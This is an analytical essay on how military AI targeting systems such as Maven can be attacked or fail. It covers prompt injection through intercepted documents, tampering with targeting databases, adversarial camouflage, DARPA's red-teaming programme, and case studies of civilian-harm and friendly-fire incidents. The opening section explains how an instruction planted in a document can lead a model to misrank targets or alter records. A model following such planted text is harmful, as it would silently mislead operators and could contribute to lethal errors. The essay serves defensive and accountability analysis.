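A language model receives the user's request and the documents it must analyse as one sequence of text. It has no completely reliable way to separate the user's instructions from sentences in a document that look like instructions. An attacker can exploit this by writing a command into a document that the system is likely to process, which is usually called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data, only a way to get the text into a document the system will read.

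The false instruction affects only the answers for which the model processes that document, and at first it changes neither the model nor the database. Suppose an officer asks for the ten most important missile sites, and an intercepted message contains text that leads the model to rank one site much lower. The officer sees a plausible list of ten, with no sign that another site would have been on it. The risk is greater if the model can use tools, for instance to search databases, send messages or update records, because a false instruction can then lead to an action. An instruction that leads the model to edit a record would leave an error behind after the document is gone.

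Developers have trained models to ignore such text, with partial success. How often an injected instruction would work against the language model in Maven isn't public. Filtering alone is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a filter on Maven's 6 million pages a day catches 99 percent of those with false instructions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. An enemy who plants 200 such pages still has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the filter's mistakes are independent. The filter also flags about 6,000 legitimate pages a day, which someone has to check or throw away. The model may not follow an instruction that gets past the filter, but a determined enemy can keep trying.

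Commercial users can reduce the danger by giving the model only documents from people they trust. An intelligence service can't do this, since captured papers, intercepted messages and enemy social media are among the things it most wants the model to analyse.

### Altered and planted records

An attacker with write access to a targeting database can change the facts stored in it without manipulating any AI model. The attacker might get that access by hacking, through an insider, or by controlling an outside source whose entries the database copies automatically. The change takes effect the next time the software looks up the altered facts, even if the sensors and models are all working properly.

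Suppose the software warns the operator whenever an aim point is within 500 metres of a site on the no-strike list. If an intruder moves a hospital's entry by a kilometre, the warning doesn't appear, and to the operator this looks the same as having no hospital nearby. An intruder can also plant a false record that the operator will see, such as a house listed as a headquarters, in the right format and with a date and a source. If other systems have copied the record, they will seem to confirm it, as the *Rosco Poplar*'s instruments did with its false position. A new image of the site might reveal that the hospital's entry is wrong, but an image of the house probably wouldn't show who had been meeting there.

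A few deliberate changes are hard to find among honest mistakes. Suppose a database has 10,000 records, of which 200 contain ordinary errors and an intruder has altered ten more. A random audit of 500 records will find about ten of the ordinary errors, but has only a 40 percent chance of including any of the altered records. If it does, the auditor will probably mistake the alteration for a clerical error or an outdated entry, like the one apparently behind the strike at Minab, and simply correct it.

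A false database entry is easier to fix than a backdoor in a trained model. Once defenders find the entry, they can correct it in minutes, whereas removing the backdoor may require retraining the model.

### Would an enemy bother?

Sceptics make three good points about attacks on image models. The most common is that an enemy rarely has a copy of the military detector, and the toy model above shows how much that matters. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) offer a reply in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, armed forces may adapt a public one, and adaptation usually changes only a small part of it. An enemy can download the original and look for weaknesses that are likely to remain in the adapted version. Kunertova adds that an enemy might steal the military model through espionage or hacking. A model that a government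 trained in secret on its own data should be safer from attacks developed on a public model, but it could still be stolen and would cost more.

Evidence from Shrestha and colleagues suggests that attacks transfer unpredictably from one model to another, which only partly supports the sceptics' further claim that they transfer poorly. The researchers designed their pattern against two models and tried it on several others. At the same viewing angle, its success rate ranged from 1 percent on one segmentation model to 88 percent on another. The most vulnerable model was one they had not designed the pattern for, although they flag an anomaly in that model's results. This unpredictability is a small concern for the defender and may be a larger one for the attacker. Few commanders would risk a missile launcher on a pattern when they can't see the enemy's screen and won't know whether its success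 rate is 1 percent or 88 percent until the vehicles move.

The strongest objection is that ordinary camouflage may be enough to fool a detector. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested a military-vehicle detector trained only on pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles. They used branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage (which is also meant to work outside visible light), none of it designed against the detector. Mean average precision fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones, and to 54.1 on those with foliage alone.

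The pictures, however, were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, so the camouflage mainly led the detector to confuse one type of vehicle with another. The defender can also adapt. When Stein and colleagues added artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data, the score rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. They did not compare netting with adversarial patterns or look at cost. Still, armies already own nets, which also work on human observers. A printed pattern would have to be a good deal more effective to justify using it, and the tests on vehicles give little reason to expect that it would be.

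These objections have little force against false instructions or database tampering. Neither attack requires knowledge of the model's weights or depends on distance, angle or light, and branches and netting can't replace them. An enemy with limited resources would probably do better to tamper with the system's text inputs and records than to use deceptive paint.

### DARPA's tests, and whether it has happened

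The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has worked on these attacks for several years. An earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, focused on defences and on shared tools for testing them. The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a team to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions. The team will combine the methods described here with ordinary hacking and electronic warfare where useful.

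According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the systems under test include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (laser ranging) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The attackers have to consider several sensors at once, which is much harder than fooling one camera. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about the system. This should provide some of the evidence missing from the argument about access by showing how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less.

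Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises. If that schedule started in February, the exercises would end around March 2027, which may be why no results appear to have been published yet. Even good results would apply most directly to vehicles that navigate themselves, and less to a headquarters system like Maven.

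None of the four kinds of attack appears to have been publicly confirmed against a fielded battle management system. DARPA writes that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and mentions data poisoning, physical patches and the theft of models. That statement doesn't cover someone who breaks into a database and changes a record, which needs no new technique. It also isn't strong evidence that the attacks fail. According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, who runs SABER, says that no well-developed capability exists to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerability to them. An armed force that can't test its systems for these attacks may also struggle to recognise one.

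## How a wrong result can go unnoticed

Armed forces often learn that a strike killed civilians only because someone outside the military tells them. In the American air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, more reports of civilian deaths came from aid groups, journalists and social media than from the military's own checks. If nobody outside sees the harm, or nobody believes the people who do, the strike can stay on record as a success.

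### What staff check after a strike

Staff can often tell from an overhead picture whether a weapon hit its aim point and destroyed what stood there, but they can seldom tell from a picture of rubble whether the building was what the target list said. If the assessor takes the target's identity from the file that justified the strike, an error in that file carries over into the assessment. For example, if a false record lists a house as a headquarters and a bomb destroys the house, the assessor will be right that the building was destroyed but will wrongly report it as a headquarters.

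In a New York Times investigation reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Azmat Khan examined 1,311 of the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. The military had judged 216 reports, about 16 percent, credible. It had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also examined it. Assessors regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to establish whether there were any.

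The Times visited the sites of nearly 100 of these incidents and found hundreds of deaths missing from the official count. It had obtained fewer than half of the assessments, and most of the strikes came before the military used AI to find targets. Investigators also couldn't easily visit towns that the Islamic State still held. But none of those difficulties has gone away, and software that speeds up strikes doesn't help investigators reach the sites any sooner.

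The military first recorded some of the errors in those files as successes. In July 2016, American special forces reported killing 85 fighters near Tokhar, in northern Syria. The Times found that the Americans had hit houses where villagers were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. In April of that year, the military reported killing Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for the Islamic State, in a strike that also killed four civilians. Months later, he was arrested on the Turkish border. If he had stayed in hiding, the report of his death might never have been corrected.

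US Africa Command announced that a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). A Pentagon inquiry found that those responsible had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

Africa Command now acknowledges a total of six civilian deaths from its strikes in Somalia. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, puts the number at up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The true figure could be well below 170, because Airwars depends heavily on local reports and it is often unclear who carried out an attack. After fighting around the town of Jamaame in November 2025, a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths but couldn't say which forces had caused each one. Africa Command confirmed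 strikes in the area but concluded that the evidence did not link them to the deaths (UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*). It did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. Its conclusion is defensible if there is little evidence, but that will usually be the case when a command doesn't talk to witnesses.

### Why a rise in false alarms is hard to see

A detector with a low error rate can still produce more false alarms than correct alerts when real targets are rare. Suppose a search area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector finds 90 of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects, which gives 198 false alarms. Only 90 of the 288 alerts, or 31 percent, are right, because there are 99 harmless objects for every target.

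Now suppose an attacker raises the false-alarm rate to 3 percent, perhaps with decoys. There are then 297 false alarms, and the share of alerts that are right falls to 23 percent.

Staff can't see that share directly, because they learn whether an alert was right only if someone later establishes what the object was. To tell 23 percent from 31 percent, they would need to know whether each of roughly 200 alerts was right. (This allows a 5 percent risk of seeing a change that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one, and assumes that they know the old figure exactly.) A unit that gets reliable answers about five alerts a day would need 40 days, while an attacker might need the deception to work for only one night.

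A rise in the total number of alerts, here from 288 to 387, would be a quicker clue, but the total also rises when the unit searches a larger area or points its sensors at a busier road.

Bad weather can have the same effect as the attack. If cloud cuts the number of targets found from 90 to 60 and leaves the 198 false alarms unchanged, the share of correct alerts again falls to 23 percent. Someone who knows only that the alerts have become less reliable can't tell whether deception or weather is the cause.

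Staff probably won't investigate a fall of a few points in Maven's accuracy if they are used to it halving in bad weather. According to Military Times, Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage, decoys and changing desert terrain among the things that cause the system trouble.

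These figures are old for such software, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since claimed that its models match or beat people. It is also unclear what the 60 percent measures. Testers probably showed the software a set of objects and counted how many it named correctly. The figure is unlikely to be the share of all objects that the software labels correctly, because in the example above a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 9,900 of the 10,000 objects, or 99 percent. If testers only counted correct names, a person reviewing alerts can infer little from the figure about the number of false alarms, which is what they most need to know.

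### How an attack passes for a fault

The investigator of a wrong alert will usually find an innocent explanation, because most wrong alerts have one. In the example, the attacker causes 99 of the 297 false alarms, and the other 198 would have occurred anyway. Attacks probably cause a far smaller share in most real systems. If one error in 50 comes from an attack, an investigator who always blames the software or the operator will be right 98 percent of the time and miss every attack.

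To check a result more reliably, an investigator needs the original sensor data and a record of what the software did with it. A false signal may leave traces in a raw radar recording that don't survive in the fused track. If the system kept only the track, the investigator has nothing to compare it with.

Sometimes the records don't show whether AI was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said that month that computer vision had helped to find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian and wrote to al-Rawi's family. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the command had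 "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

In this case the military recognised the death but apparently couldn't trace the part software had played in it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they don't cover the technology used to choose the target. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong or notice when that rate changes.

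### Mistakes as training data

A wrong strike that stays on record as a success could also lead the next version of the software to repeat the mistake. Suppose reviewers approve 81 of the 90 correct alerts in the example and 20 of the 198 false ones. The force strikes all 101 objects and records 101 destroyed targets. If developers later train the software on these records as confirmed examples of targets, about a fifth of the examples will be mislabeled.

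This is worse than random labelling error, which tends to partly cancel out. The 20 wrong examples are the harmless objects that looked most like targets to both the software and the reviewers, so they reinforce the model's existing confusion. Developers may miss the problem if they test the new model on the same records. A model that correctly ignored the 20 harmless objects would find only 81 of the 101 supposed targets and score 80 percent, while one that repeated every mistake would score 100 percent.

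No public account seems to describe this happening with Maven, and careful developers would check their labels against other evidence. But bad training data has caused trouble before. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data, according to Military Times.

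### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

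The Pentagon does not appear to have published that inquiry's report, although the officials said in September that it had been nearly finished for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold it until at least after the congressional elections. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not said what caused the strike.

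At Minab, the American military's own record was false because it was out of date, and nobody alleges an information attack there.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website. But American intelligence still classified the site as a Guard facility.

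In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s product that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

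The age of the satellite pictures, which many accounts blame, can't be the whole explanation unless the pictures were too poor to show the walls and the playground. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls and the playground were already there by then. A reviewer may have looked at a picture of a school and seen a military building because the file labeled it as one.

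The work in the last days before the war was hurried because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this took several minutes. These times exclude the later review by lawyers and commanders.

The school's site went into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it among the first day's targets. It then went through further human review. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all started from the same database entry, their approvals were not independent, and the later ones added little to the first. It is unclear whether Centcom used target vetting for this site, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence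 behind a target.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. These staff seem to have trusted a check that the software may not have performed, which goes beyond ordinary automation bias. If they took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound, the software made them more confident without giving them new evidence.

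Palantir said that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. That may accurately describe its contract, and it is compatible with the officials' account of what the staff believed. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that the Minab record may not have been the only bad one.

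The Pentagon had also dismantled most of the teams that worked to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the school's site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Their review was never mandatory, though it had become routine. A review might not have saved the school, but these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, and that work could have revealed a playground.

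### Who or what was to blame

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the site had probably come from a target list people had compiled over decades, according to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought people had failed to notice changes in satellite pictures and missed public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. An internet search might have revealed the school, since it appeared in Iranian business listings.

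Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames the military's target selection process. She thinks arguing about whether AI was involved distracts from that process and from the Pentagon's retreat from measures to protect civilians.

Both articles appeared months before officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, software helped move it quickly onto a list of targets, and some users assumed the software was checking for such errors. No public evidence shows that AI picked out the school by itself. The sources also have their own interests. An official explaining a disaster may prefer to blame software or budget cuts, while Palantir and people who helped build the military's AI programmes have reason to blame the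 data.

Haste was probably not the main cause, because the record had been wrong for about nine years, and staff had reviewed the site several times when there was no war to prepare for. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence. At ten minutes per target, 20 people could have searched for evidence on all of the first day's 1,000 or so targets in a little over eight hours, though ten minutes is a guess and some sites would need much longer. Haste did matter if it was the reason nobody made such a search.

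### Why people noticed

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the administration first publicly suggested that Iran was responsible, but that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

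Counts of the dead vary. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call it a girls' school. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Crootof gives at least 175. In March Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180, which nobody had independently confirmed, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best of these, since it is itemised and lower than his own government's earlier claims.

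The error was unusually easy to recognise. More than 100 children died in a building with its own website, beside a town full of witnesses, and anyone could buy satellite pictures of it. A wrong strike on an empty warehouse or an isolated house would leave much less evidence, and few people would look for it, so the number of known mistakes is a poor guide to the total.

A record that an enemy had falsified could have passed the same reviews, and investigators might then have blamed the age of the database.

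### Maven's first years in Somalia

Airwars has tried to find out whether civilian harm changed when Maven was new. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, the software arrived at an airbase there.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' figures, which document 64 strikes in the period before Maven's arrival and 153 in the period after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes followed by reports of civilian deaths or injuries rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

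Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The change from one in seven to one in five could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. If they correspond to 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a difference at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

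American policy changed at about the same time as the software. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even without AI. Shabibi acknowledges these factors, and also that the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI.

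The data have weaknesses too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The last year of the comparison may therefore be more complete than the others. The same page puts civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The study's two minimums total 104 for only four years, which is more than the page's minimum for the whole campaign. The most likely reason is that the study also counts strikes that sources attribute to the United States on weaker evidence.

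The headline of Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gets the order of events right, but it will lead many readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, which the data can't show. The study's more careful claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is better supported. Even so, if the software had made each strike somewhat safer, the looser rules could have hidden the improvement. Manson's book reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. It apparently doesn't report their accuracy in Somalia, where much of their training footage came from.

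Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's part is clearer. During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An accuracy test that checks only whether the software found a vehicle would count this detection as correct.

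## Unplanned interactions among automated systems in recent wars

An unplanned interaction occurs when systems that each work as designed together produce a result that nobody intended. Suppose an army fits its vehicles with jammers that switch on when they detect a drone's radio link. It also gives its own drones software that completes an attack alone if the link fails. Both systems pass their tests. Then a friendly drone flies over a friendly column, a jammer cuts the link, and the pilot can no longer call off the drone as it heads for the nearest vehicle that resembles its target.

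Testing each system separately won't reveal unplanned interactions, and testing combinations quickly becomes impractical. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Testing groups of three or more adds to that number, and so does retesting after software updates.

How easily people can prevent these interactions depends on who owns the systems. Within one force, a commander can impose common identification codes and compare the records afterwards. This is harder for allies, who often have separate networks, commands and secrecy rules. Enemies share nothing and try to make each other's systems fail, so one side may have intended part of the result. Russian jammers, for example, are meant to throw Ukrainian drones off course. If jamming explains the stray drone that a Romanian fighter shot down over Estonia in May 2026, Russia probably intended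 to divert the drone but not to cause the shootdown. Interactions between enemies could also escalate a conflict, which is a separate problem.

The strict definition excludes broken equipment, which engineers can repair. If every part works, they have to change how the parts fit together instead. Most real cases involve both problems.

### The USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea.

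The cruiser had the latest version of the Aegis combat system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Software built the tracks and combined data from several sources. The captain decided to fire, so the ship was not shooting on its own in automatic mode.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that identification had failed in several places at once. The "identification friend or foe" equipment had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old information, and sometimes it didn't match transponder replies to the tracks in a network that pools several ships' radar data. The operators on duty did not know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

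Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times (2025). People on the *Gettysburg* believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis, the Yemeni group that the carrier's jets had just attacked, were firing such missiles that night.

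It mattered a great deal that the operators did not know about the transponder fault. Suppose 20 friendly jets and one missile are approaching. If the equipment works and misses only 1 percent of friendly replies, the expected number of silent friendly jets is 0.2, against one silent missile. A silent track then has about a 17 percent chance of being friendly. If the equipment misses half of the replies, ten friendly jets are silent, and the chance rises to about 91 percent. The screen shows the same missing reply in both cases. (These numbers are invented, and a crew would also look at speed, height and course.)

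People were slow to correct the mistake. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the ship had labelled a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order might not have saved either jet. But the crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet, and five minutes would have been long enough to fire at it.

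Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose) and that people at several levels could have prevented it. In a short public summary, reproduced in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Navy blames too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the strike group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier.

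That summary does not mention the equipment. Navy officials told reporters that the software problem affecting friend-or-foe identification was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and no other is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet. That record supports the Navy's emphasis on this ship and its crew, but it may also mean that other crews had been compensating for the same fault without anyone fixing it. For example, a captain who had trained with the carrier for longer might have known when its jets were due back, regardless of what his screen showed.

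The *Gettysburg* case doesn't meet the strict definition of an unplanned interaction, because some of the equipment was faulty. It comes close, though, because one of the faults was in how two systems exchanged data, and each system could plausibly have passed a test on its own.

### The *Hessen*, February 2024

Ten months earlier, a German frigate in the Red Sea had fired at an American drone whose transponder was off. German officials date the incident to 26 February 2024 and American officials to the 27th. According to the German defence ministry's account in TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*, the crew of the *Hessen* saw an unknown drone and tried to identify it through US forces but failed. The ship then fired two missiles. Both missed, apparently because of technical faults, and the crew discovered that the target was an American MQ-9 Reaper.

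The ship's radar had detected the drone, but the crew could not identify it, a German navy spokesperson said in Task & Purpose's *German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea*. The public accounts don't describe which mode the frigate's combat system was in. The crew asked its allies about the target before firing, so it was presumably making the decision itself, and human pilots were flying the Reaper remotely.

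The *Hessen* belonged to the European Union's Operation Aspides, which was outside the command and communications structure of the American-led Operation Prosperity Guardian, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. Sources disagree about which operation the drone belonged to. An American official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was flying for Prosperity Guardian, while the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that it was on a separate counter-terrorism mission.

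If the American official is right, two naval missions protecting the same merchant ships failed to share who was flying where, and a better link between them might have solved the problem. The link might not have helped if *Der Spiegel* is right, because the people running the counter-terrorism mission might have kept the drone's position from both naval missions.

American and EU officials began a review, according to Navy Times (2024), but no findings appear to be public. Overt Defense's *German Frigate Hessen Shoots Down Two Houthi Drones In Red Sea* (2024) says nobody had told the crew about the Reaper. The crew's suspicion was understandable, since the ship shot down two Houthi drones soon afterwards.

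In one respect this is a better example of an unplanned interaction than the *Gettysburg*, because nobody has reported a fault in the identification equipment. A drone may switch off its transponder to hide from enemies, and a warship under threat has good reason to be wary of a silent aircraft. Each practice makes sense on its own, but together they nearly destroyed a friendly drone. However, people chose both practices, and a malfunction in the missiles probably saved the Reaper.

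### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which some observers took to mean a ground-based missile battery. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the consensus suspect and presented the incident as a warning about AI in weapons.

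By then, other reports already suggested that a pilot was responsible. People familiar with the incident said on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) recounts that the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. The American jets also had pilots, so if these sources are right, automation was limited to things like the fighter's radar and the missiles' guidance.

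Nobody has explained publicly how the identification failed. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an allied pilot should first query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. It isn't clear whether the Americans' transponders were on. The former pilot thought the survival of all six crew members suggested that the missiles were small heat-seeking ones fired from behind. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, in his view, so a visual check should have worked if the Kuwaiti pilot made one.

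The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait the day before, and CENTCOM said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

The official record still has few details. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but doesn't identify who or what shot them down. Air Force Times (2026) states as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 did. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) said in late September that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification.

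On the reported facts, the case shows that a person can make this kind of mistake without a complex battle management system to mislead him, but it shows almost nothing about autonomy. When an automated system hits a friendly aircraft, it would therefore be wrong to assume that a person would have done better, though one incident can't show which of them errs more often. The case also shouldn't count as three separate errors, because a pilot who has decided that the first aircraft in a formation is hostile will probably think the same of the other two, much as the *Gettysburg*'s crew extended one false belief to several jets.

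### Jammers, drones and interceptors in Ukraine

Ukraine is the most likely place to find real interactions among automated systems, because both armies fly huge numbers of drones and constantly jam each other's. A jammer blocks every receiver on its frequency, including those on its own side. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a drone 5 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from an equally powerful friendly jammer receives the noise 100 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. A drone is therefore at particular risk when it crosses its own front line.

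Coordination helps, but it leaves gaps in the jamming. If a unit turns off its jammer for ten minutes each time a friendly drone passes, six separate flights an hour will keep it off continuously. The unit can assign its drones and jammers different frequencies, but this works only until the enemy switches to the frequency left unjammed.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Enemy jamming, friendly jamming, technical faults and pilots' mistakes all contribute to these failures. There is no reliable public figure for the share lost to friendly jamming. Pilots often can't tell which side is jamming them, because the picture breaks up the same way in both cases.

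The two main ways to protect a drone from jamming have opposite effects on human control. A drone that trails an optical fibre doesn't need a radio link, so the pilot can steer it or turn it away until the end. A drone that guides itself after losing its link may also reach the target, but nobody can stop it. Usually the pilot has already chosen the target and the software only follows it for the last stretch, which limits the possible errors. The risk is much greater if the software can choose a new target, as Ukrainian intelligence says the Russian V2U can. Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that correctly identifies a vehicle's type could still attack its own side.

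A friendly jammer and a self-guiding drone could therefore reproduce the invented example at the start of this section. No public account appears to confirm that this has happened. If it did, the people nearby would probably blame an enemy drone, and the wreckage might not show whether they were right.

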